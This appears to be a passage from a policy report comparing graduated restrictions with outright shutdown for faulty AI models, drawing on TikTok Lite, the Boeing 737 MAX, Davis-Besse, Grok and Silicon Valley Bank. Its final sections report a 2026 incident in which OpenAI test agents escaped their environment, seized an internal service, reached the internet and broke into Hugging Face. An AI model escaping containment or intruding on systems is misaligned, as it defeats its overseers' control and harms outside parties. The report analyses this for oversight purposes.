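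With these invented numbers, the mild sanction works better only when the developer has little to gain from ignoring the fault. If ignoring it is worth 20 to the developer, even a certain sanction of 10 will not deter it. A sanction of 100 would, provided the authority applied it in more than 20 per cent of cases. The comparison also treats the two sanctions as alternatives, whereas a ladder includes both. The table adds a third policy, in which one in ten of the developers that receive the mild sanction go on to receive the severe one.

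| Policy | Calculation | Expected weight |
|---|---|---|
| Severe sanction only | 2% × 100 | 2 |
| Mild sanction only | 60% × 10 | 6 |
| Mild sanction, then severe in one case out of ten | 60% × 10 + 6% × 100 | 12 |

Half of the ladder's weight comes from its severe sanction, which is the point Ayres and Braithwaite make about the top of the pyramid. But the one-in-ten figure holds only if an authority with a mild option will still go on to the severe one, and opponents deny that it will. If it never does, the ladder's weight falls to 6, which is still more than 2. In this example, then, displacement reduces the gain in deterrence without cancelling it. None of the three policies is enough to deter a developer with 20 at stake.

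The calculation has other limits. It uses the true probabilities, but a developer acts on its own estimates, which a single visible shutdown might change more than dozens of rate limits would. It treats a loss of 100 as ten times as bad as a loss of 10, though managers may give much more weight to a loss that would bankrupt their company. It ignores delay, although a penalty imposed after two years of litigation deters less than the same penalty imposed next week. Expected weight also reflects only deterrence, not the harm that each measure prevents directly.

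### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 the European Commission threatened TikTok with a partial measure, and the company backed down within two days. TikTok had introduced TikTok Lite, a version of its app, in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking content or inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as Amazon vouchers, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* describes. The Commission feared that the rewards programme would be addictive, particularly for children. Under the Digital Services Act, TikTok should have assessed the programme's risks before launching it.

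On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce its risk assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards programme throughout the EU until it had assessed the programme's safety. SCL's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok regarding Tiktok Lite* notes that the Commission could have renewed the suspension if necessary and proportionate. The threat applied only to the rewards programme. Thierry Breton, the responsible commissioner, said "we stand ready to trigger DSA interim measures" unless TikTok proved the feature safe, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

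TikTok handed in the assessment by the new deadline of 23 April, a Commission spokesperson told Euronews (*TikTok suspends rewards in Lite app in the wake of EU probe*, 2024). On 24 April, the last day for its reply to the threatened suspension, it announced that it was voluntarily suspending the programme. According to the Commission's statement, republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), TikTok stopped the rewards at once for new users in France and Spain and promised to stop them for everyone else there by 1 May. The suspension would last an initial 60 days, during which TikTok would not extend the programme to other EU countries. In August it promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme*, 2024).

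The Commission therefore got what it wanted without imposing the measure. The threat probably caused the suspension, given the sequence and timing of events and TikTok's reference to the regulators' concerns. The threat was easy to believe because suspending a new feature in two countries would have disrupted few people. But the small size of the demand also made it easy for TikTok to comply, so we can't tell from this case how much of the effect came from that and how much from the threat's credibility. TikTok also risked larger sanctions. Engadget's *TikTok Lite axes ‘addictive as cigarettes’ reward-to-watch feature* (2024) notes that companies can be fined up to 6 per cent of their global revenue under the Act.

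On the day TikTok suspended the rewards, President Biden signed the sale-or-ban law, which the company later challenged in *TikTok v. Garland*. Supporters of graduated restrictions would predict this contrast, but the American demand was so much larger that the company would probably have resisted it however credible the threat.

### Where the comparison with war fails

Unlike an enemy state, a developer has revenue to protect, operates under the regulator's laws, and expects to deal with the same officials again. If it defies an order, the regulator can go to court or direct a cloud provider to cut off a hosted model, and the developer cannot retaliate in kind. The regulator mainly fears customers' losses and the political reaction, and it can reduce both by arranging substitutes for the model. Strategists in the 1950s had no comparable way to reduce the harm of nuclear war. A regulator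 can therefore make the threat of shutdown itself more credible, while Taylor and Kahn could only add milder options short of all-out nuclear war.

The military comparison holds better between governments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a ladder for states that want to stop a rival from gaining dominance through AI. It runs from espionage and covert sabotage through cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. They want states to make the ladder clear in advance so that a rival does not mistake sabotage for the start of a wider war. Their proposal concerns projects that threaten the balance of power and offers little guidance to a regulator deciding whether to restrict a faulty product at home.

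Even a credible threat works only if the developer can do what the authority asks. In June 2026 officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. If no such safeguards existed, no penalty could have made a developer provide them. A developer in that position can still withdraw the model, but it will need a stronger reason to withdraw it than to repair it.

The model itself may not respond to threats. Schelling remarked that threats often fail to control madmen and small children, and Ayres and Braithwaite wanted some sanctions that incapacitate irrational offenders instead of deterring them. A model that gives out dangerous instructions because of a fault in its training will keep doing so however credible the threat of further restrictions is, so restricting it helps only by preventing harm while the restriction is in force. An AI system that could anticipate countermeasures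 might behave differently, as Gruetzemacher supposes, but it might also study each restriction and adapt to it.

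## How partial fixes create false reassurance

The threshold model assumed that the developer knows how much of the harm a restriction will prevent. In practice, developers have to estimate it, and one who estimates too high will leave a dangerous model in service and believe the danger has passed. False reassurance of this kind can arise in three ways:

- People overestimate what the measure does.
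- People feel that they have met their duty to act because they have done something, and stop asking whether it was enough.
- The public sees action and loses interest, so the authority no longer feels pressure to go further.

Better testing can correct an overestimate of how well a restriction works, but it helps less if officials have stopped asking whether the restriction is enough, or if the public is no longer paying attention.

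### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose, as before, that the possible harm is 1,000 and its probability is 20 per cent, and that shutdown means a loss of 100 and the restriction a loss of 10. A developer who believes that the restriction prevents 60 per cent of the harm expects a total loss of 90, made up of 80 in remaining harm and 10 from the restriction. That is less than the loss from shutdown, so the developer restricts the model. If the restriction in fact prevents only 20 per cent of the harm, the expected loss is 170. That is less than the 200 expected from doing nothing, but 70 more than the loss from shutdown.

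The developer has little room for error because, at this probability, the restriction is better than shutdown only if it prevents more than 55 per cent of the harm.

The overestimate also distorts decisions at other probabilities. The developer thinks restriction is worthwhile above 1.7 per cent and shutdown above 22.5 per cent, but the correct thresholds are 5 per cent and 11.25 per cent. Between 1.7 and 5 per cent, the developer restricts the model when it would be better to leave it alone, but the loss is small. The larger losses occur between 11.25 and 22.5 per cent, where the developer only restricts the model when it should shut it down.

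Acknowledging uncertainty about the restriction's effect does not change the developer's initial choice, but it makes testing valuable. Suppose the developer thinks the restriction is equally likely to prevent 20 per cent of the harm or all of it. The average is still 60 per cent, so the expected loss is still 90. If a quick test could establish which is true, the developer would keep the restriction if it worked, for a loss of 10, and shut the model down if it didn't, for a loss of 100. The expected loss would fall to 55, so the test is worth up to 35 if the result arrives before the harm occurs.

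### Finding the error in time

Waiting to see whether anything bad happens is a poor test of a restriction. In the example, if the restriction works by lowering the chance of a single disaster, the chance of no disaster is 92 per cent when it prevents 60 per cent of the harm and 84 per cent when it prevents 20 per cent. A quiet period is therefore almost as likely with the bad restriction as with the good one. The number of requests a filter blocks is not much more informative, because the developer also needs to know how many dangerous requests got through.

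A direct test would measure how often people can still do what the restriction is supposed to prevent. Suppose testers collect 20 independent methods of misuse that worked before the restriction, and try them again afterwards. About 8 should still work if the restriction stops 60 per cent of such attempts, and about 16 if it stops 20 per cent. If the developer decides that the restriction has failed when 13 or more methods still work, it will wrongly fail the better restriction about 2 per cent of the time and wrongly pass the worse one about 3 per cent of the time. A team could run a test this small within days.

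The test result is only as reliable as the testers' choice of attack methods. A filter trained on known attacks will stop most of those but may miss others, so testers need to try new methods and repeat the test as attackers adapt. They should also check whether blocked users have moved to another account or another of the company's products, in which case the restriction has moved the harm rather than prevented it.

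### Experiments with a nudge and a carbon tax

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) tested whether a mild measure reduces support for a stronger one. They asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding whether to tax carbon emissions at $40 per ton. Some could only accept or reject the tax. Others could also choose a "nudge", which would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out, and they could choose both.

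In the later experiments, some participants decided on one policy before they heard about the other. The table compares support for the tax with and without the nudge.

| Participants and conditions | Support for tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for tax with the nudge, or after it | Could chance easily explain the drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% | No |
| 401 people, same experiment repeated | 72% | 63% | Possibly |
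| 399 people, with the tax's costs emphasised | 46% | 38% | Yes |
| 402 people, costs emphasised again | 45% | 26% | No |
| 400 people, offered a nudge about pensions instead | 44% | 44% | No drop |
| 409 people, one policy after the other | 61% | 43% | No |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school, one policy after the other | 76% | 59% | No |

The drop ranged from 8 to 19 percentage points, and an exact repeat of the first experiment found a smaller drop than the original. Combining the environmental experiments, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein estimated an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to moderate. Expertise offered little protection, since more than half of the policy graduates they surveyed had worked in jobs that influenced public policy. A nudge towards retirement saving also reduced support for expanding social security, although this result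 was less certain among the graduates. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

The pension result suggests that people didn't just feel they had done enough good for one day. If they had, any nudge should have reduced support for the carbon tax, but only a nudge aimed at the same problem did. The result doesn't rule out that people felt they had dealt with climate change in particular.

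A final experiment tested whether information could undo the effect. Support for the tax was 70 per cent when participants considered it first and 60 per cent when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers explained how little the nudge would reduce emissions, support for the tax rose to 72 per cent. Participants also rated the nudge as less effective, but they supported it about as often as before.

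Overestimation does not seem to be the whole explanation. Support for the tax also recovered, to 73 per cent, when participants learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. In the earlier experiments, even people who knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to choose it when the nudge was available. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suspect that people want to avoid the cost of the tax and are tempted to exaggerate what the cheap alternative can do. A company that would lose revenue in a shutdown has a similar motive to believe that its filters work well.

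Other research gives mixed results. In a Japanese survey published in 2017, Seth Werfel found that people supported government action less after he reminded them of their own efforts to save energy. But Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that drawing attention to personal sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it. Both studies concern people's own behaviour, which is less like a regulator's restriction than the nudge is.

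The choices in the nudge experiments were all hypothetical, but the experiments show that the availability of a mild measure can reduce support for a stronger one, even when people could have both. A regulator cannot restrict a model and shut it down at the same time, so a restriction will unavoidably displace some support for a shutdown. The practical lesson is to state a restriction's expected effect when announcing it.

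### The Boeing 737 MAX between two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A badly calibrated sensor had set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the 737 MAX keep flying. On 7 November it issued a directive on how pilots should respond if it happened again, while Boeing worked on the software. This partial measure left the fault in place and relied on pilots to overcome it.

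The FAA completed an analysis of the risk on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. Its analysts expected a fleet of 4,800 aircraft to have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nothing improved (Marco Eagle, *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes*, 2019). Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House Transportation Committee, accused the agency of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety (quoted in Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019).

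The estimate implied a small risk in the short term, though it sounds alarming. If the accidents were spread evenly over the fleet and the years, there would be about one fatal accident for every 14,000 years of service by a single aircraft. Fewer than 400 were flying at the time, so the estimated chance of another fatal accident in the following three months was roughly 1 per cent. An official who trusted the estimate could have thought it reasonable to rely on the directive until Boeing finished the repair.

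The second crash came on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX went down with 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, after regulators in many other countries had done so. After two crashes in less than five months in so small a fleet, it is much more likely that the estimate was too low, although an event with a 1 per cent chance does sometimes happen.

One doubtful assumption was that pilots would react in time. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), DeFazio said the FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. Boeing already had contrary evidence from a 2012 simulator test, in which one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and "found this catastrophic", according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee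 Report*. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the result. An alert that would have shown pilots that two sensors disagreed also did not work on most of the aircraft, and Boeing employees who knew this had not told the airlines.

The FAA therefore relied on an estimate of the directive's effectiveness that a test had already called into question, but the company with the most to lose from a grounding had the result. The same problem could arise if a regulator accepted a developer's word that its filter works. Overconfidence in the directive was probably not the only cause. In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, called the first crash a "one off" and blamed poor piloting, according to the House Transportation Committee. An official who thinks an accident will not recur has less reason to check whether the remedy works.

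The committee's majority staff wrote its report, and DeFazio was a persistent critic of the FAA, but the account of the simulator test rests on an internal Boeing email. It is harder to say what the FAA would have done if it could not have issued a directive. It might have grounded the aircraft, or it might have waited, in which case the directive did not take the place of a grounding.

### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

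The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, but then accepted a milder measure. In early 2001, operators of another plant had found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. If a nozzle broke off, cooling water would escape, and if the safety systems then failed, the core could melt. In August 2001, the NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or justify a delay. The inspection required shutting down the reactor.

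FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff had good reason to refuse, because all six of the other operating reactors built by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles. By 21 November the staff had sent the agency's commissioners a draft order to close Davis-Besse by the end of the year, on the ground of a potentially hazardous condition there.

About a week later, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary about the draft order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered the same day to shut down by 16 February, six weeks earlier than it had planned, according to an inquiry by the NRC's Inspector General reproduced in *Davis-Besse* (Arora, 2013). Until then, it would lower the temperature of the cooling water from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, limit maintenance on safety systems and assign an operator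 to respond to a leak.

The staff discussed the offer on 28 November and voted twice. The first vote was on whether to accept the offer or go ahead with the order, and three people voted for the order. The manager in charge then asked whether a nozzle was likely to break off, or some other serious accident to happen, before 16 February. Everyone agreed that it was unlikely, and the NRC dropped the order. The second vote applied a lower standard than the draft order, which said that the NRC could not be assured of safety without an inspection. The staff now had only to think that disaster was improbable within a few weeks. One of the three dissenters, Long, later told the commissioners in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* that various parties had misdescribed his disagreement.

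*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, quotes an official who called the temporary measures "window dressing" because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow a crack in seven weeks. NRC staff put more weight on the dedicated operator, but after agreeing to the delay they learned that FirstEnergy meant to give the task to someone with other duties. The two sides later settled this misunderstanding.

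The NRC also estimated that the extra weeks would add about 1 in 200,000 to the probability of damage to the reactor core. That was ten times the limit suggested by its own guidance for temporarily relaxing a plant's safety rules. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion. They also thought a proper analysis would have shown that the estimate was so uncertain that its value was doubtful.

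FirstEnergy shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found cracks of roughly the size and number that the NRC had predicted. In March they also found a pineapple-sized hole that nobody had been looking for, where leaking boric acid had eaten through the six-inch steel lid. Less than a centimetre of stainless steel lining, which engineers had not designed to hold pressure, was keeping the cooling water in. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. The plant stayed closed for two years.

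The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected most of the Inspector General's criticism in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, which he wrote on behalf of all the commissioners. He said that the draft order had been a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify a delay, that the inspection had confirmed the staff's judgement about the cracks, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion the staff had not known about.

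Meserve has a point. The corrosion had probably developed over several years, so an inspection in December would have found much the same hole. The compromise did not cause the hole, but it kept the reactor running for about six more weeks with a lid close to failure. When the staff weighed the risk of those weeks, they considered only the danger from cracks. A partial measure can work as expected against a known danger and do nothing about one that people have missed.

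Only a shutdown could have revealed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Many NRC staff told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation, though the commissioners denied that the agency required such proof. GAO described this as a "Catch-22", because nobody could get the proof while the reactor was running. Keeping the reactor running therefore had little value as a source of evidence, although such evidence is sometimes a reason to restrict a system rather than suspend it. An AI developer faces the same difficulty if it must take a model out of service to examine a fault properly.

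It is unclear why the NRC compromised. The Inspector General concluded that it did so largely to spare FirstEnergy expense. Meserve denied this, and GAO found no records that settled the matter. Fear of a legal fight should not have been decisive, since the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary said he had told the NRC that the plant would close voluntarily if the agency's experts remained unconvinced. If the agency had not asked for an alternative, it would probably have got the shutdown in December. This makes Davis-Besse a clearer case of displacement than the 737 MAX.

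### Grok's image restrictions in January 2026

Unlike at Davis-Besse and in the case of the 737 MAX, outsiders could see how much danger remained with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on the social network X. Around the start of 2026, users had it alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or underwear, and many of the results appeared publicly on X.

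On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of users, but subscribers could still make the same images, and people who didn't pay could still use the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January.

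On 14 January, X announced a stricter limit. Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and X would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. California's attorney general announced an investigation the same day. Ofcom welcomed the new limit but continued its investigation, and the European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

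Here the weak measure made the public and regulators angrier, and X replaced it within five days. This was probably because the harm was visible, and victims and journalists could show that it was continuing. The Grok case is therefore evidence against the idea that every partial measure will reduce pressure for further action.

The later limit may have reassured people more than was justified, since a plausible fix can make people less vigilant when an obviously inadequate one would not. Indonesia and Malaysia had restored access by early February, after the company promised further safeguards. At about the same time, Reuters reported that its journalists could still get sexualised images of people from the Grok chatbot, even after telling it that those people had not consented.

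### Failures leave better records than successes

Boeing and Davis-Besse are well documented because something went badly wrong. When a partial measure works, there is usually no inquiry, so a collection of official reports will make such measures look worse than they are. NRC officials told GAO that they used the same process for about 1,500 licensing decisions a year. Most had nothing to do with closing a plant, but few people outside the industry have heard of any of them. In the same autumn, the NRC attracted little attention when it allowed another reactor, D.C. Cook Unit 2, to run 19 days past the inspection deadline, partly because the reactor had already been shut for about a month that year.

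The threshold example suggests how large the distortion might be. Suppose regulators impose 200 restrictions in cases where the probability of harm would otherwise be 20 per cent, believing that each restriction prevents 60 per cent of the harm. They are right in 100 cases, but in the other 100 the restriction prevents only 20 per cent. On average, harm follows in 8 of the first hundred cases and 16 of the second. If every harm leads to an inquiry, two-thirds of the inquiries will concern an overrated restriction, although only half of the restrictions are overrated.

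The objection is therefore sound, but not every case that avoids an inquiry is a success. In this example, 176 decisions end without harm, but in 84 of them (48 per cent) the regulators overrated the restriction and were lucky. Davis-Besse was nearly one of these cases. The lining held, and without the inspection the reactor would have looked like proof that the compromise was safe.

The cases can show that false reassurance happens, and how, but not how often. The nudge experiments avoid selection bias because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random and counted every answer, but they measured opinions about hypothetical policies. To find out how common the error is among AI developers, someone would have to randomly sample restrictions, including those after which nothing happened, and compare the protection each developer expected with what testers could still get the model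 to do.

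## When harm moves faster than escalation

A developer that knows exactly how well each restriction works can still act too late. If it tightens restrictions one step at a time, it has to wait after each step to see whether the measure is enough, and the harm continues in the meantime. How much the delay matters depends on how fast the harm grows. Spending three days on milder restrictions may make almost no difference to one danger but make another thousands of times worse.

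### Where the time goes

The time between the start of a harm and a full shutdown has four parts. The table compares an authority that can only shut a model down with one that imposes increasingly strict restrictions before a shutdown.

| Part | What happens | Shutdown only | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm and traces it to the model | Same | Same |
| Decision | The people responsible agree on a measure | Once, but perhaps slowly because the measure is drastic | Probably quick for the first rung, then again for each further rung |
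| Dwell time | They wait to see whether the measure is enough | None | Once for each rung below shutdown |
| Execution | Staff carry out the measure | Once | Once for each rung |

Graduated restrictions add waiting time between steps, and the authority must decide on and carry out each step separately. But it will probably make its first decision sooner than it would with a single shutdown. Detecting the harm takes equally long either way, and if nobody notices it for a week, the wait between steps hardly matters. If control is lost faster than people can make decisions, which Gruetzemacher thinks possible, even a single shutdown is too slow unless it is triggered automatically.

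### How dwell time multiplies harm

If a harm doubles at regular intervals of length d, then after time t it is 2^(t/d) times its starting level. An authority that spends 24 hours on each of three rungs before shutting the model down gives the harm 72 hours to grow. The last column of the table shows the longest the authority could spend on each rung without the harm more than doubling, if the rungs did nothing to slow it.

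| Doubling time | Growth in 72 hours if the rungs do nothing | Growth in 72 hours if the rungs halve the growth rate | Longest stay on each rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 4,096 times | 64 times | 2 hours |
| 24 hours | 8 times | 2.8 times | 8 hours |
| 7 days | 1.35 times | 1.16 times | 56 hours |
| 30 days | 1.07 times | 1.04 times | 10 days |

If harm doubles every six hours, it doubles twelve times in 72 hours. Restrictions that halve the growth rate reduce this to six doublings, which means much less harm but still 64 times the original amount. If harm doubles every 30 days, it grows by only about 7 per cent in 72 hours, and the authority has time to see what each restriction achieves.

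An authority should therefore set the time it spends at each level of restriction in proportion to the harm's doubling time, d. If it will accept growth by a factor of M and the restrictions don't slow the harm, the total time before shutdown should not exceed d × log₂M. A fixed 24 hours per level would be dangerously slow for some harms and needlessly hasty for others.

A restriction that reduces a harm without slowing its growth gains little time if the harm grows quickly. If a filter blocks 60 per cent of a harm that doubles every six hours, the harm returns to its old level in about eight hours. If the harm doubles every 30 days, it takes about 40 days to return to that level.

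Supporters of graduated restrictions can reply that an authority with no milder option may hesitate. Suppose such an authority argues for four days before ordering a shutdown, while an authority with graduated restrictions imposes the first after one day and shuts the model down three days later. If the harm doubles every six hours and restrictions halve its growth rate, it grows by a factor of 65,536 under the first authority and 1,024 under the second. But if the first authority needed only one day to order the shutdown, the harm would grow by a factor of just 16. Graduated restrictions therefore reduce harm only if the authority would otherwise hesitate for long enough before ordering a shutdown.

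The authority also has to estimate the doubling time from a few early cases. If it assumes 24 hours and the true figure is six, it expects the harm to grow eightfold over three days, but the harm grows 4,096-fold. If it makes the opposite mistake, it escalates through the restrictions too quickly and may order an unnecessary shutdown. When the harm would be severe and the shutdown is easy to reverse, it makes sense to plan for the shortest plausible doubling time.

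Real harms do not double forever, because they run out of victims, targets or attackers. Some grow at a constant rate, so a three-day delay adds only three days' worth of harm. Others are complete after a single event, such as the release of instructions for a pathogen, and for those any wait before escalating may be too long.

### The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank

A danger can also speed up, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, which weakened over more than a year and then collapsed in two days. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, from its review of its own supervision, the bank grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. Its customers were mainly technology and life-science companies, and most of their deposits were uninsured. The bank invested most of these deposits in long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

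Bank supervisors have a ladder of their own. They can issue findings that a bank must address, lower its rating, draw up an informal agreement called a memorandum of understanding, or take formal enforcement action. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review shows how slowly they climbed it:

- In November 2021, supervisors issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors want it.
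- In May 2022, they issued three more about governance and risk management.
- In August 2022, they lowered the bank's ratings for the first time since at least 2017.
- They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss and was trying to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and management expected to lose over $100 billion more on 10 March. Together these sums came to about 85 per cent of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed it on 10 March. When Wachovia failed in 2008, depositors withdrew about $10 billion over eight days. At that pace, Silicon Valley Bank would have taken about a month to lose what it lost on 9 March.

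Supervisors lost most of the time deciding whether to act. The Federal Reserve calls their approach "too deliberative" and describes a culture of seeking consensus and more evidence. After the liquidity findings in November 2021, staff doubted whether they could reasonably change a rating they had given only in July. They also told the bank that year to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Staff told reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof, although no formal policy required this.

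Supervisors took months over a rating downgrade and an informal agreement, even though both are mild measures compared with closing a bank. This counts against the claim that authorities will act early if they have milder options. Those options help little if officials demand nearly as much evidence for a warning as for a closure.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, nevertheless wanted wider use of intermediate measures. In a letter accompanying the review (Federal Reserve, 2023), he proposed higher capital or liquidity requirements for badly managed banks until they improved their controls. Supervisors generally did not impose such requirements at the time. He also wanted supervisors to feel able to act under uncertainty. His proposals suit the slow decline of 2022, when supervisors could have spent weeks or months on each step, but they would have been useless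 on 9 March. An authority that expects a danger to speed up like this needs a rule for when to skip the remaining steps, as well as one for when to move from each step to the next.

The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that the reviewers wrote with hindsight and in under seven weeks. They had not supervised the bank, but they worked for the institution they were judging. They do not claim that faster supervision would have saved the bank, and they write that stricter requirements might not have saved it.

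### OpenAI's measures from June to October 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's response shows in unusual detail how one developer escalated. Its measures were not strictly graduated restrictions on a deployed model, because they applied to training, testing and internal use, not a public product. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer-facing products was continuing. The table is based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the company's later statements.

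| Date | Event | OpenAI's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity during a cybersecurity test | Staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal software service | Takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service is running under tighter rules | Resumes the tests |
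| 8 July | Agents reach the internet | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None, because OpenAI does not know |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads staff to connect the agents with the break-in | Stops the tests and cuts network access |
| 23–29 July | Staff find a further version of the research model still running | Shuts down the research models in stages |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes its new safeguards | Announces that it paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest run |
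| 28 August | New security requirements are in place | Restarts the largest run |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access | Pauses training and internal use of its most capable models |
| 1 October | OpenAI completes repairs and tests | Resumes both |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the attack and a forthcoming model called Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety policy, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)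 states that Astra was not involved in the attack, but that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

METR, one of two research organisations that investigated the attack at OpenAI's request, found that hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery "within hours" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Going from one agent to 200 takes between seven and eight doublings, so even if "within hours" meant a whole day, the number of agents doubled about every three hours. The number of agents is only a rough guide to the harm, and growth was limited, with about 700 agents eventually taking part. But a ladder of restrictions with 24 hours on each rung would have been far too slow.

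The delay in July, however, came almost entirely from detection. The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July, and OpenAI received the alert that led it to the agents more than eight days later. The first containment measures followed within a day. Roughly nine-tenths of the time passed before anyone at OpenAI had a decision to make, so a single shutdown switch would have been no faster than graduated restrictions. The AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, according to Thubron in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*. That is longer than the 12 days between the agents' escape and OpenAI's discovery of its role.

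Shutting the models down also took time. OpenAI had shut down most work with the research models by 23 July and stopped all training and use of the main one on 25 July. It then found and shut down another version on 29 July, nine days after learning that its models were involved. A developer may need days to stop a model completely, even when no customers use it.

OpenAI's new procedure is meant to shorten the two early delays. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting dangerous activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Even harm that doubled every three hours would grow by only about 26 per cent during an hour's delay. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

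OpenAI, the company responsible, claims in hindsight that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert is not enough, because staff received one on 27 June and let the test continue. The more important change may be that staff must now show that an alarm is false before they can continue.

### Were the steps too small, or simply too late?

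One reading of these events is that OpenAI's measures were too small and it lifted them too soon. The evidence from before the attack supports this well. On 27 June, the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, they found a serious compromise, repaired the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing within two days. Agents reached the internet the next day through a different flaw. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the conditions that existed before, which is close to what happened here.

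Stopping the test in June would have been easy and caused little disruption, because the test had no customers and OpenAI needed nobody's permission. Under the threshold model, a developer with so little to lose by stopping should act even when the probability of harm is very low. OpenAI failed to act because it misjudged the danger. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. The operators in Ohio in 2003 also had a measure available with little downside and did not know they needed it.

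OpenAI would probably have prevented the attack if it had kept its cybersecurity tests off until it understood how the agents were cooperating. The company concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Hindsight makes those signals look clearer than they were, but agents had already gained internet access without permission in May, and an internal team noticed around then.

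The opposing reading is that nothing OpenAI did from 20 July onwards could have reduced the harm, because it was already over. Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The August pause could only prevent a repetition, so it would be unfair to call it a failure for not stopping the July attack. The relevant evidence is what happened after OpenAI lifted the pause.

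The evidence that OpenAI restarted its largest training run too soon is mixed. Another model gained internet access 23 days after the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the incident to a research model and a configuration error, which does not establish a connection with the restarted run. But during the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, and the agents found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI had strengthened and tested those systems before the August restart, so the flaws suggest that it restarted before it knew how secure they were.

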